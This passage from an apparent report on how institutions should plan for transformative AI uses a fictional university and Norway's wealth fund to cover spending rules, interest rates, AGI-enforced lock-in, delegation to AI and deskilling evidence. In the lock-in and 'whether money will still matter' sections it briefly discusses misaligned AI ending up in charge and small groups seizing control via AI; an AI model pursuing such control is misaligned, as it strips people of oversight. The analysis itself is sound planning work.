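A spending rule limits how much of a fund may be spent each year. In his August 2026 speech, Tangen worked out what Norway's 3 percent limit would mean if shares fell as they did in the Great Depression. The fund is worth about 22,000 billion kroner, about 70 percent of it in shares. If shares lost 80 percent of their value, the fund would shrink to 9,680 billion. Three percent of that is about 290 billion a year, about half of the 579 billion the state planned to spend in 2026. The fund pays for a quarter of the national budget, so the government would have to replace or cut an eighth of the budget.

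Three percent of 22,000 billion is 660 billion, and the government was spending 579 billion, which is 81 billion less than the rule allowed. That margin would help in a small crash, but this one would cut the limit by more than half. If the government kept spending 579 billion afterwards, it would be taking 6 percent of the fund each year.

Tangen thinks a full depression is less likely now because central banks have better tools, such as emergency lending. He describes a lost decade as the ultimate test of the fund. Tax revenue would fall and unemployment benefits would cost more, so politicians would be most tempted to overspend while the fund was small. Norway lets the government exceed the 3 percent limit in a crisis if it goes back below it before too long, but a slump could outlast several governments.

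If Wexcombe held the same mix of assets, an AI correction would reduce its £2 billion endowment to about £1.3 billion, and a 4 percent payout would fall from £80 million to £52 million. The council could keep paying £80 million, but with real returns of 4 percent the endowment would run out in about 27 years. If the crash came soon, that would be long before the loan ended. A percentage rule protects later students by making today's students bear the loss at once, while a fixed payment protects today's students and leaves the loss to later ones. The council could compromise by basing the payout on the endowment's average value over the past three years.

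Norway also has a rule that keeps about 70 percent of the fund in shares. The fund therefore buys shares after a large fall and sells them after a rise, when panic or excitement might lead people to do the opposite. This works well if prices recover, but it would add to the fund's losses if AI had permanently reduced most companies' earnings.

### A test in which AI succeeds

AI does not succeed on a transformative scale in any of Norway's four scenarios. This is understandable, because the analysts are looking for events that would cause large investment losses in the short to medium term, and success would probably make many investments more valuable. But an institution can be worse off even if its investments do well. In *Cheap tutors*, Wexcombe loses £150 million a year in fees. To replace that income at a 4 percent payout, the endowment would have to grow from £2 billion to £5.75 billion,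 and donors have restricted how the university can use most of the money.

Norway's government has a similar problem. Its fund pays for a quarter of the budget, and other revenue pays for the rest. If AI halved that other revenue, the fund would have to pay out two and a half times as much as it does now to keep spending at the same level.

In *The AI Story Arc*, a Thinking Ahead Institute presentation, Urwin, Hall and Johnson (2026) advise funds to judge risk less by volatility and more by scenarios and by whether an organisation would survive. Most of their advice is about using AI to invest better, though, and Wexcombe also needs to know how AI would affect its fees and pensions.

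An AI success test should cover the institution's income and commitments as well as its investments. Wexcombe could start with these assumptions, which are invented but easy to change.

| What changes | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The ten largest companies triple in value and all others lose a third | Shares gain 16% |
| Interest rates | Real rates rise from 2% to 6% | An inflation-linked bond that makes one payment in 20 years loses 54% |
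| Fees | Half as many students enrol | Income falls by £150 million a year |
| Wages | Half as many staff pay into the pension fund | Contributions halve, but the pensions already promised stay the same |
| Longer lives | Pensioners live ten years longer | The chemist's pension lasts 33 years instead of 23 |
| Taxation | A new tax takes a third of the payout | £80 million becomes £53 million |

The first result assumes that the ten largest companies make up 21.3 percent of Wexcombe's shares, as they do in Norway's fund. If Wexcombe had capped them at half that, its shares would lose 8 percent instead of gaining 16. If a private company or a foreign state owned the successful AI and every listed company lost a third of its value, Wexcombe's shares would lose a third. A cap would limit losses in an AI correction but remove one of the few hedges an endowment has against AI's success.

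*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests as a rough guide that AGI itself and whatever it needs, such as computer chips and electricity, would rise in value, while anything it replaces would fall, including companies whose main strength is a well-trained workforce. But investors might not get most of the benefit. *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that owners of capital rarely capture most of the gains from truly fundamental inventions, and uses Gutenberg as an example. If AI became cheap and easy to copy, Wexcombe's students could gain far more from it than its endowment would.

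The council should test longer lives and changes in interest rates together. Suppose the chemist's pension is £20,000 a year, rising with inflation. If the pension fund earns 2 percent a year above inflation, it needs about £366,000 when she retires to pay her for 23 years, or £480,000 for 33 years. At 6 percent, 33 years would cost only £285,000, so the higher rate would more than cover the extra decade. But at 1 percent, 33 years would cost £560,000. A pension fund is therefore most at risk if AI greatly improves medicine but interest rates fall.

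Taxes are hard to predict, but a government that collected less income tax would have to tax something else, and a large endowment is an easy target. An expert council warned in January 2026 that political tensions could expose Norway's fund to higher taxes, new regulations or, at worst, confiscation. The council was writing about geopolitics, but the fund's size and visibility would also attract a government short of money because of AI. The economist Basil Halperin says in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that taxing the winners from AI and sharing the money is ideal in theory, but that doing so in practice is a hard and neglected problem.

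### What AI would do to interest rates

The interest-rate assumption is the hardest to choose, because economists disagree even about whether advanced AI would raise or lower rates. They usually start with a person deciding whether to lend a pound for a year. She consumes c this year and expects to consume c(1 + g) next year, where g is the growth rate of her consumption. If she lends the pound at a real interest rate r, she gets 1 + r pounds back.

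An extra pound matters less to her when she is richer. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to consumption raised to the power −θ, where θ measures her aversion to unequal consumption over time. If θ is 1, doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra pound. She also discounts next year at a rate d, because she is impatient and might not be alive. She has no reason to lend more or less when the pound she gives up is worth as much to her as the money she gets back:

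c^(−θ) = [(1 + r) / (1 + d)] × [c(1 + g)]^(−θ)

The c's cancel, which leaves 1 + r = (1 + d)(1 + g)^θ. When the rates are small, this is approximately

r = d + θg

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this formula, the Ramsey rule, to AI. With d at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31 percent. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill everyone, so in either case borrowers must offer them higher interest. In the formula, expecting extinction raises d. Share prices are harder to interpret, because the prospect of extinction would lower them and the prospect of faster growth could raise or lower them.

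Chow and colleagues also found that countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher long-term real interest rates. Their evidence comes from ordinary growth rates, so applying it to growth of 30 percent is a large extrapolation. In an earlier post, they concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away or markets were badly wrong.

Halperin still broadly held this view in March 2026, when the American 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but not unusual by historical standards. He thought this rate showed that investors weren't confidently expecting anything like 30 percent growth soon, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5 percent.

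Investors could be fairly worried about AI even at a rate of 2.75 percent. Suppose the real rate would otherwise be 2 percent, so that a promise of £1 in 30 years is worth 55 pence today. If investors thought there was a 20 percent chance that money would be worthless by then, they would pay only 44 pence, and the rate would be about 2.8 percent. Wexcombe therefore can't infer from the actual rate whether investors see a one in five chance of this or never think about it.

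The formula also leaves out uncertainty. People save more when they don't know how rich they will be, which lowers the interest rate by about θ²/2 times the variance of growth. If θ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 1 to 5 percent would raise the rate from 3 to 11 percent. But if the standard deviation of growth also rose to 20 percentage points, the rate would fall back to 3 percent.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth isn't a single thing. Chow and colleagues discuss a related problem with new goods. If AI made it possible to buy an extra decade of healthy life in 2040, people might save heavily for it even though they expected to be rich. They might also keep saving if they mainly cared about having as much as their neighbours.

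AI's effect on interest rates may depend on who owns it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by the economist Caleb Maresca, models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and its income goes to households in proportion to their wealth. Households compete to build up wealth before this happens, and one-year interest rates rise to 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. But according to a Blockworks newsletter, a second paper by Maresca found that automating most work with AI could lower interest rates even while growth accelerates.

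The market evidence fits the simple theory poorly. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American government bonds around 30 major AI releases. Yields, the returns that buyers receive, fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. In a simple model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome.

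Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might make wealthy people richer, who save more of their money. It might leave the people who buy safe bonds poorer while shareholders gain, or it might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The data can't show which explanation is right.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates put the US natural rate about one percentage point higher than in 2020. But their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases, so AI news doesn't seem to explain the rise. However, investors may learn about AI gradually, from company earnings and from using it, and a study of release days would miss that.

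Forecasters and officials are divided too. A Reuters column reports that the Institute of International Finance and Barclays both expect successful AI to raise the natural rate, because companies will want to invest more. Silicon Continent's *r without g* makes a similar case, arguing that if AI creates many more assets, asset prices will fall and long-term rates will rise. At the Federal Reserve, Michael Barr agrees that AI would raise the rate, but its chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will reduce costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates. Wexcombe should therefore test both higher and lower rates.

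### Spending slowly or quickly

Wexcombe also has to decide how much to spend before AI changes the value of its money. Pension trustees mostly can't make this choice, because they owe particular payments on set dates, but foundations often can. Wexcombe has this choice only for the £800 million that donors didn't restrict.

Suppose this money earns a real 4 percent a year. The council could pay out 4 percent and keep the fund going forever, or pay out 10 percent, in which case the fund would shrink by 6 percent a year. Over the 12 years to 2038, the results would be:

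| Payout | Spent by 2038 | Left in 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | £384 million (48% of the starting capital) | £800 million (100%) |
| 10% | £699 million (87%) | £381 million (48%) |

The faster payout spends an extra £315 million by 2038 and leaves £419 million less. If money does equal good in whichever of those years it is spent, the faster payout is better when a pound left in 2038 is worth less than about 75 pence spent earlier. Ord forecasts an even chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2038. If money lost half its usefulness when AI arrived, a pound left in 2038 would be worth 75 pence on average, and the two payouts would do about equal good. If money lost less than half its usefulness, the slower payout would be better.

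The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for patience. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* introduces it with the example of $1,000 invested at 5 percent a year, which would grow to about $131,500 in a century. The interest-rate formula shows that a patient donor might gain by waiting because market rates partly compensate for most people's impatience. A donor who cares as much about people in 2126 as about people today earns that compensation without being impatient herself.

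*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) considers what happens when patient and impatient donors support the same cause. In the simplest cases, the impatient donors do all the early spending and the patient donors do all the later spending. Impatient donors also have an advantage because they move first. For example, if a neighbouring foundation spends everything on scholarships by 2035, it can leave Wexcombe to pay for them afterwards. Trammell finds that, in a variety of circumstances, patient donors should invest everything for long periods before spending anything.

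If transformative AI made savings worthless, the case for waiting would depend on how long the donor waited. After 12 years, $1,000 would have grown to about $1,796, but on Ord's forecast it would have only a 50 percent chance of still being useful. Its expected value would be about $898, so waiting 12 years would be a mistake. After a century, it would have grown to $131,500. Ord gives a 10 percent chance that transformative AI takes longer than that, so the expected value would be $13,150 and waiting would look excellent. This result depends almost entirely on the tail of one philosopher's forecast. It also assumes that the donor's institution will last and that people in 2126 will need the money as much as people do today.

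The case for spending faster is strongest if the money is meant to affect how AI turns out. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concluded tentatively that funders of AI safety should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They thought the actual rate was at most 3 percent. In most cases, their best schedule did 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the interest.

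*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a donor who pays for research and for influence over how AI develops. The donor has reason to start early, because research and influence build up over time, but also reason not to spend everything at once, because each extra pound does less good than the one before. The model also includes investment growth and a possible "fire alarm" shortly before AGI, after which the donor knows when AGI will arrive and wants to spend all the remaining money. Wexcombe's council meets only a few times a year, so it might not be able to approve that spending before AGI arrived.

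A university can't simply apply their advice, because safety research is useful only if it comes before the AI it is meant to make safe, whereas a scholarship could still help someone afterwards. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another spending model, in which money left after AGI still has value, though each additional pound adds less. The best payout depends heavily on that assumption, and nobody has experience to base it on.

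### Whether money will still matter

In an AI-mediated future, courts still enforce ownership, so Wexcombe would keep its endowment. The money might matter more than it does now, because people who could no longer earn a living from their work would depend on those who owned assets. Teaching and legal advice might cost almost nothing, while land and electricity became expensive. If Wexcombe wanted to keep a campus where people met, it would need to budget for those higher costs.

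An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), considers two extremes: "doom", in which AI kills everyone, and "bliss", in which AI produces so much that nobody lacks anything money could buy. Savings are useless in both, so bond prices can't show which one investors expect. Doom is an AI-decisive future, but bliss may or may not be, since an elected government could preside over it.

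In an AI-decisive future between these extremes, a small group might take control, leave most people alive and keep some goods scarce. Wexcombe's wealth would then depend on whether the new rulers recognised its property. Owning shares in many countries would help if the group controlled only one of them, but much less if it controlled the world's payment systems, because most investments are electronic records kept by other institutions. Norges Bank admits that its fund depends on such systems and on a predictable legal framework, and that many of these conditions are outside its control. If these conditions broke down, the endowment could fail just when Wexcombe needed it, as the State Reserve Fund's bonds did.

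This gives the council a reason to spend some money early without running down the whole endowment. It could set aside £100 million of the unrestricted £800 million and spend it over ten years on work that would be most useful before anyone took control, such as training staff to judge AI systems and funding research on how courts could check automated policing. The other £700 million would continue to pay out 4 percent a year. If AI then developed slowly or proved easy to manage, Wexcombe would have given up about £4 million a year in later income, less than 1 percent of its present budget.

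## Rules, delegation to AI and the upkeep of human skill

If Wexcombe's council sets aside £100 million to spend over ten years, many of the members who vote for the plan will leave before the money runs out. Their successors could cancel it, for good reasons or bad ones. The council therefore has to decide how tightly to bind later members. It faces a similar decision when it hands a task to AI, because doing so is much riskier if nobody can take the task back.

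### Binding successors or leaving them free

A charter states the purposes for which an institution may use its money and powers. A restricted gift limits the use of a single sum, such as a bequest for training translators. An amendment threshold makes a rule harder to change, usually by requiring a large majority or two votes some time apart. Norway did this when it put its State Reserve Fund in the constitution. A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless members renew it.

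Suppose the council has 21 members. If changing a rule requires a two-thirds vote, eight members can keep it in place indefinitely, even if the other 13 think it is doing harm. If the rule instead expires every ten years and can be renewed by a simple majority, it continues only if at least 11 members vote to renew it each time.

Institutions can use high voting thresholds to protect their purposes and sunset clauses to limit how long rules for achieving them last. Wexcombe's promise to vouch honestly for what its graduates know should make sense whatever AI can do, but a later council might be tempted to weaken it when money is short. A rule that lecturers must mark every essay depends on a guess about technology, so it should expire unless the council renews it. However, a useful rule can also lapse because a busy council forgot about it or too few members came to the meeting.

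Courts can also redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose if the original one has failed, under a doctrine called cy-près (Norman French for "as near as possible"). In 1867 a Massachusetts court applied it to a bequest from Francis Jackson, who had left money to turn public opinion against slavery. The United States had abolished slavery since his death, so the court directed the money towards educating freed people.

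Courts are more reluctant to change the terms of a bequest if its purpose is still possible. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth around $10 million for the needy and other good causes in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. The shares turned out to be worth more than $250 million, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but a Californian court refused in 1986.

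AI could create both kinds of problem, by doing nearly all translation or by making an endowment far too large for its purpose. Wexcombe could still train translators even if few of them ever found work, so a court might not call that purpose impossible. English law is somewhat more generous, because it also allows a change when the purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money. But a case takes time and needs a working court.

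Writing a fallback into each new gift would be easier. For example, the terms could let the council spend the money on other language teaching if fewer than ten students apply for the translation course in each of three years. For gifts it already holds, Wexcombe could ask living donors what they would want if a gift's purpose failed. Their answers might not bind a court but would help it decide.

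### How AGI could make a purpose permanent

Institutions have usually drifted from their founders' wishes, because trustees die, staff have their own aims, and courts reinterpret old documents. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AGI could prevent this drift. That could produce lock-in, where some feature of an institution or society cannot be changed for a very long time. The argument assumes an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence. The paper considers whether lock-in would be feasible and does not estimate how likely it is.

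An AGI could preserve a founder's wishes in far more detail than a document can. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created, and they didn't write enough for anyone to work out what they would have said. A founder could spend months discussing hard cases with an AGI, and trustees could consult it centuries later. Computers can also correct errors in the record. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of getting a digit wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and among five copies about once in 100,000. A fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would keep them in different places.

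The institution would also need workers who carry out these wishes faithfully, and people always want other things too, such as status. Developers could test an AGI in many simulated crises and might learn to read its reasoning directly. Relying on AGI workers depends on solving alignment, which nobody has done. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve it with enough time and effort. They expect that if people fail but keep building more capable AI, misaligned AI could end up in charge, so failure wouldn't bring back ordinary human politics.

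An AGI's goals might gradually change as it keeps learning. To prevent this, the institution could load a fresh copy of the original AGI whenever an important question came up, tell it only what it needed to know, and follow its judgement. The institution could also take a majority vote among AGIs with slightly different experiences. A very cautious institution could keep its AGIs away from any argument that might change their minds, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

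The last step is to survive opposition. Here Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers set it up together. It could then watch potential rivals closely and stop them from building dangerous weapons. They conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years.

History seems to count against them, since Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. They reply that the usual causes of collapse might disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies to invade it, and AGIs wouldn't grow old or join a coup. Leaders' deaths may matter less than people assume, though. Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

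The steps about faithful workers and changing goals are the least certain. Finnveden and colleagues know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every way an AGI's goals might change. People seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AGIs do the same, new experiences could change their values. Careful moral reasoning might also lead everyone to similar conclusions, in which case only institutions that refused to reason this way would keep unusual goals. Perhaps almost nobody would want to create a purpose that they could never change.

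A donor to Wexcombe couldn't complete the last step, because no university has uncontested power. If she gave £50 million for chemistry scholarships and appointed an AGI, trained on interviews with her, to award them for ever, Parliament could still change the law and a court could still apply cy-près. But if the terms looked foolish in 2070, human trustees would probably interpret them generously, whereas the AGI would apply the donor's 2030 views exactly, including her mistakes. Norway's State Reserve Fund had a sensible purpose but a bad investment rule, and an AGI that enforced the rule perfectly would also have lost the money.

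Some stability is still worth having, for instance to protect basic rights. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They also note that an institution can become more stable gradually, so a founder doesn't have to settle everything at the start. She could fix the purpose for 25 years, name the people who may then renew or revise it, and let an AI advise them on what she would have wanted while leaving the decision to them.

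### When committing early beats waiting

It is usually better to wait for more information before making a commitment that is hard to undo. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, describes an important exception. Some deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, just as you can insure your house against lightning only before it strikes.

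In Moorhouse's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of using AI to dominate the other. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Suppose each country values resources logarithmically, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth as much as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is the square root of 10,000 × 1. An agreement to share would give each country 5,000 units. But a country that was more than about 92 percent sure of winning would not accept an equal split.

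The leading country would also have a strong reason to break the agreement. Moorhouse suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single betrayal, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. He is unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not. Courts can enforce private deals, though in most common-law countries people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

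People may also agree to a deal before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little. Moorhouse considers capping the share of future resources people can commit, perhaps at 10 percent, and letting a later AI model cancel deals that were unwise when people made them. A review date is another safeguard. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made countries willing to sign it. But a review date can start a race, because each side wants to be stronger when talks resume.

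Wexcombe could make a small deal of this kind with a medical university of the same size, while neither knows which of them AI will hurt more. They could agree in 2027 that if only one of them loses more than a third of its students by 2037, the other will pay it £5 million a year for five years. If they waited until 2035, it might be obvious which university would need the money, and the other would refuse to sign. The deal wouldn't help if both universities lost their students to AI tutors, so Wexcombe should look for a partner that faces different risks.

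The second stage of the teaching building is different, because Wexcombe can wait without losing the chance to build it.

### What Wexcombe may hand to AI

The council can rank its decisions by asking whether Wexcombe could undo the result before it did serious harm, and whether staff could do the work again without AI.

| Rank | Can Wexcombe undo it? | Could staff redo it? | Examples | What AI may do |
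|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Room bookings, routine letters, marks for practice essays | Decide, while staff check a sample |
| 2 | Yes | No | Scheduling thousands of laboratory runs | Decide within set limits, if staff can stop it and have a simpler method to fall back on |
| 3 | Not easily | Yes | Final degree marks, dismissals | Advise a person who has already recorded a judgement and who makes the decision |
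| 4 | Not easily | No | A 40-year loan that only an AI's model supports | Supply evidence, while the council waits until independent people can check the reasoning |

Many small decisions can together be hard to undo. A rejected applicant can appeal, but if an AI unfairly rejects 5,000 people, most of them may be studying elsewhere before anyone notices. The council should therefore rank the whole arrangement by how hard it is to undo, rather than ranking each decision separately.

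Keeping a person in charge can make decisions worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, those without it 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone 92 percent. This is one trial of a model that is now old, but it shows that a person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone. If AI comes to mark final exams more accurately than lecturers, keeping lecturers in charge of marking will make some of Wexcombe's students' marks less accurate. The council might accept this so that someone can explain and answer for each mark, but it should review the choice as the evidence changes.

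Recording a judgement before consulting the AI should make it harder for a person to just copy its answer. Sánchez proposes that doctors form their own hypotheses first, but says nobody has shown that this improves results for patients.

A decision's rank can also change as staff lose practice. If Wexcombe's lecturers did no marking for ten years, practice essays could move from rank 1 to rank 2, and final degree marks from rank 3 to rank 4.

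### How people lose skill

Experts may become slower or less attentive if they stop practising, and beginners who let AI do the work may never learn to do it. Both problems are easy to miss while the AI is available, because the finished work still looks good.

The best-known evidence about experts comes from a medical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres who looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, which they used only on some days.

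In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

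AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths.

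*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is strong for advanced adenomas, which doctors found about as often as before. It is weaker for the average number of adenomas per examination, because the drop of a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, narrowly missed statistical significance.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Polyps are growths that may or may not be adenomas.

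| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors seem to have improved, but the gain almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. One of these doctors did only 14 examinations in the last phase, and by then the group had gained well over a year of ordinary experience, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

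The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may instead have relied on AI too little to lose any skill, since it didn't help them find more polyps. A temporary loss would matter less for marking essays than for an emergency in which staff had no time to regain their skill.

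*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the medical journal *Endoscopy*, discusses another study, by Okumura and colleagues. The study found that doctors' unaided detection rates didn't decline over three years, but doctors may improve in that time for reasons unrelated to AI. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs and can't show how large or lasting the effects are. Wexcombe should therefore treat loss of skill among experts as a plausible risk and measure it.

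### What happens to learners

Researchers have better evidence about learners, because they can randomly choose who gets AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with an AI that would give them the answers, and another group had no help. Both groups were then given three more problems to solve without AI. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many.

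That experiment may have exaggerated the difference, because the AI could have helped weaker participants avoid being excluded. In the second experiment, everyone took a test beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent and the group without AI 77 percent. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them might explain this. They also spent only about 15 minutes on the task, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

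AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who had AI while studying scored higher on a later test without it. AI increased the usual gain from a study session by about a quarter, and a smaller benefit remained a week later. However, students who had used AI were also more likely to break the rules of the first test.

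How people use AI may explain much of the disagreement about its effect on skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the students who benefited had mostly asked AI to explain concepts, while those who used it to write text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. It also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz than those who learned without it, and weren't significantly faster.

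*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite contests that ban AI. Such contests may select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. If so, exams without AI would help Wexcombe vouch for what its graduates know.

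Work done with AI is a poor test of what someone could do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people later solved puzzles without AI more slowly than their scores with it had suggested. Wexcombe therefore has to watch its staff work without AI from time to time.

Suppose Wexcombe marks 200,000 scripts a year and AI could mark all of them. Lecturers could still mark 5 percent, or 10,000 scripts, without seeing the AI's marks. At 20 minutes a script and £40 an hour, this would cost about £133,000 a year. If 400 lecturers shared the work, each would mark 25 scripts.

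That may be enough to keep lecturers in practice, but it is far too few to measure one person's skill. Suppose the university planted errors in some scripts to test whether lecturers had become worse at catching them. If their success rate fell by as much as the Polish doctors' rate, the university would need about 820 scripts from before the fall and 820 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Wexcombe could check this across the university every year, but a department that marked 500 scripts a year would need more than three years for the same comparison.

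### Depending on a few suppliers

Staff who can work without AI also give Wexcombe a way to leave a supplier. In *Three suppliers*, Wexcombe had too few lecturers left to refuse when the charge doubled. By the time a court intervened in 2041, the increase had cost £120 million.

Suppose Wexcombe had spent £6 million a year from 2033 to keep enough lecturers in practice, and this had deterred the supplier from raising its price. The spending would have totalled £48 million by 2041. On these figures, it is worthwhile if the chance of such a price rise is more than 40 percent, and a lower chance would be enough if the lecturers are useful in other ways. A contract with a second supplier would have cost less but done little good, because all three companies charged the same.

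AI companies also retire old models. If one model marked Wexcombe's exams in 2031 and a stricter one replaced it in 2032, students in the two years might get different degrees for equally good work. If a student appealed later, nobody could rerun the old model. Wexcombe could keep 500 scripts that lecturers had already marked and test every new model on them. It should also store each exam script with its mark and a written reason, so that a person could hear an appeal.

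Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Wexcombe could keep a copy of one of these models and run it on its own computers. The copy would fall behind newer models, and the computers would cost money, but the developer couldn't switch the copy off.

Wexcombe's contracts should require 18 months' notice before a supplier withdraws a service or raises its price above an agreed limit. With only six months' notice, the university might have to change how it teaches in the middle of an academic year. The contracts should also let Wexcombe take its data and teaching materials in a format that other software can read. A bankrupt supplier might be unable to keep these promises, so Wexcombe needs an up-to-date copy of its data and materials from the start.

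Wexcombe may have to vouch for its degrees into the 2090s, long after most of today's software has disappeared. Even perfect copies of the register are useless if only a defunct company's program can open them. The university should keep the register as plain text, with an explanation of what each entry means, and print a copy. Once a year, someone without access to the supplier's system should try to find and read 50 records chosen at random. Similarly, if AI advises Wexcombe to dismiss someone, the file needs to contain reasons that a tribunal can read, not just a link to the supplier's website.

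### Rules a board could adopt

These rules would suit Wexcombe, and other boards could change the numbers.

| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Changing the university's purpose takes two thirds of the council at two meetings six months apart | Eight of 21 members can block a change that the university needs |
| Rules about how to achieve the purpose expire after ten years unless a majority renews them | Council time, and a useful rule may expire by accident |
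| Every new restricted gift names a fallback purpose | Some donors give less or go elsewhere |
| AI may advise on what a founder or donor wanted, but people decide | Later members may drift away from the founder's wishes |
| Early deals with outsiders may cost at most £5 million a year and need a review after five years | Less protection against a large loss |
| The council ranks every use of AI and checks the ranking every two years | Staff time, and slower adoption of useful AI |
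| Lecturers mark 5 percent of scripts without AI | About £133,000 a year |
| AI contracts include 18 months' notice and a usable copy of all data | Higher prices, and some suppliers will refuse |

In an emergency, the council may need to suspend a rule, for example by letting AI settle thousands of refund claims in a week without the usual checks. Every suspension should end after 90 days unless the council votes to extend it. Otherwise, staff might get used to the arrangement and nobody would remember to end it.

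## Rehearsing the plan and deciding when to revise it

Wexcombe's council can now suspend a rule in an emergency, but it has never said who may declare one when most members are on holiday. The council could discover this gap before a real crisis by running a tabletop exercise, in which people take roles and decide what they would do as an invented crisis unfolds.

### How to run a tabletop exercise

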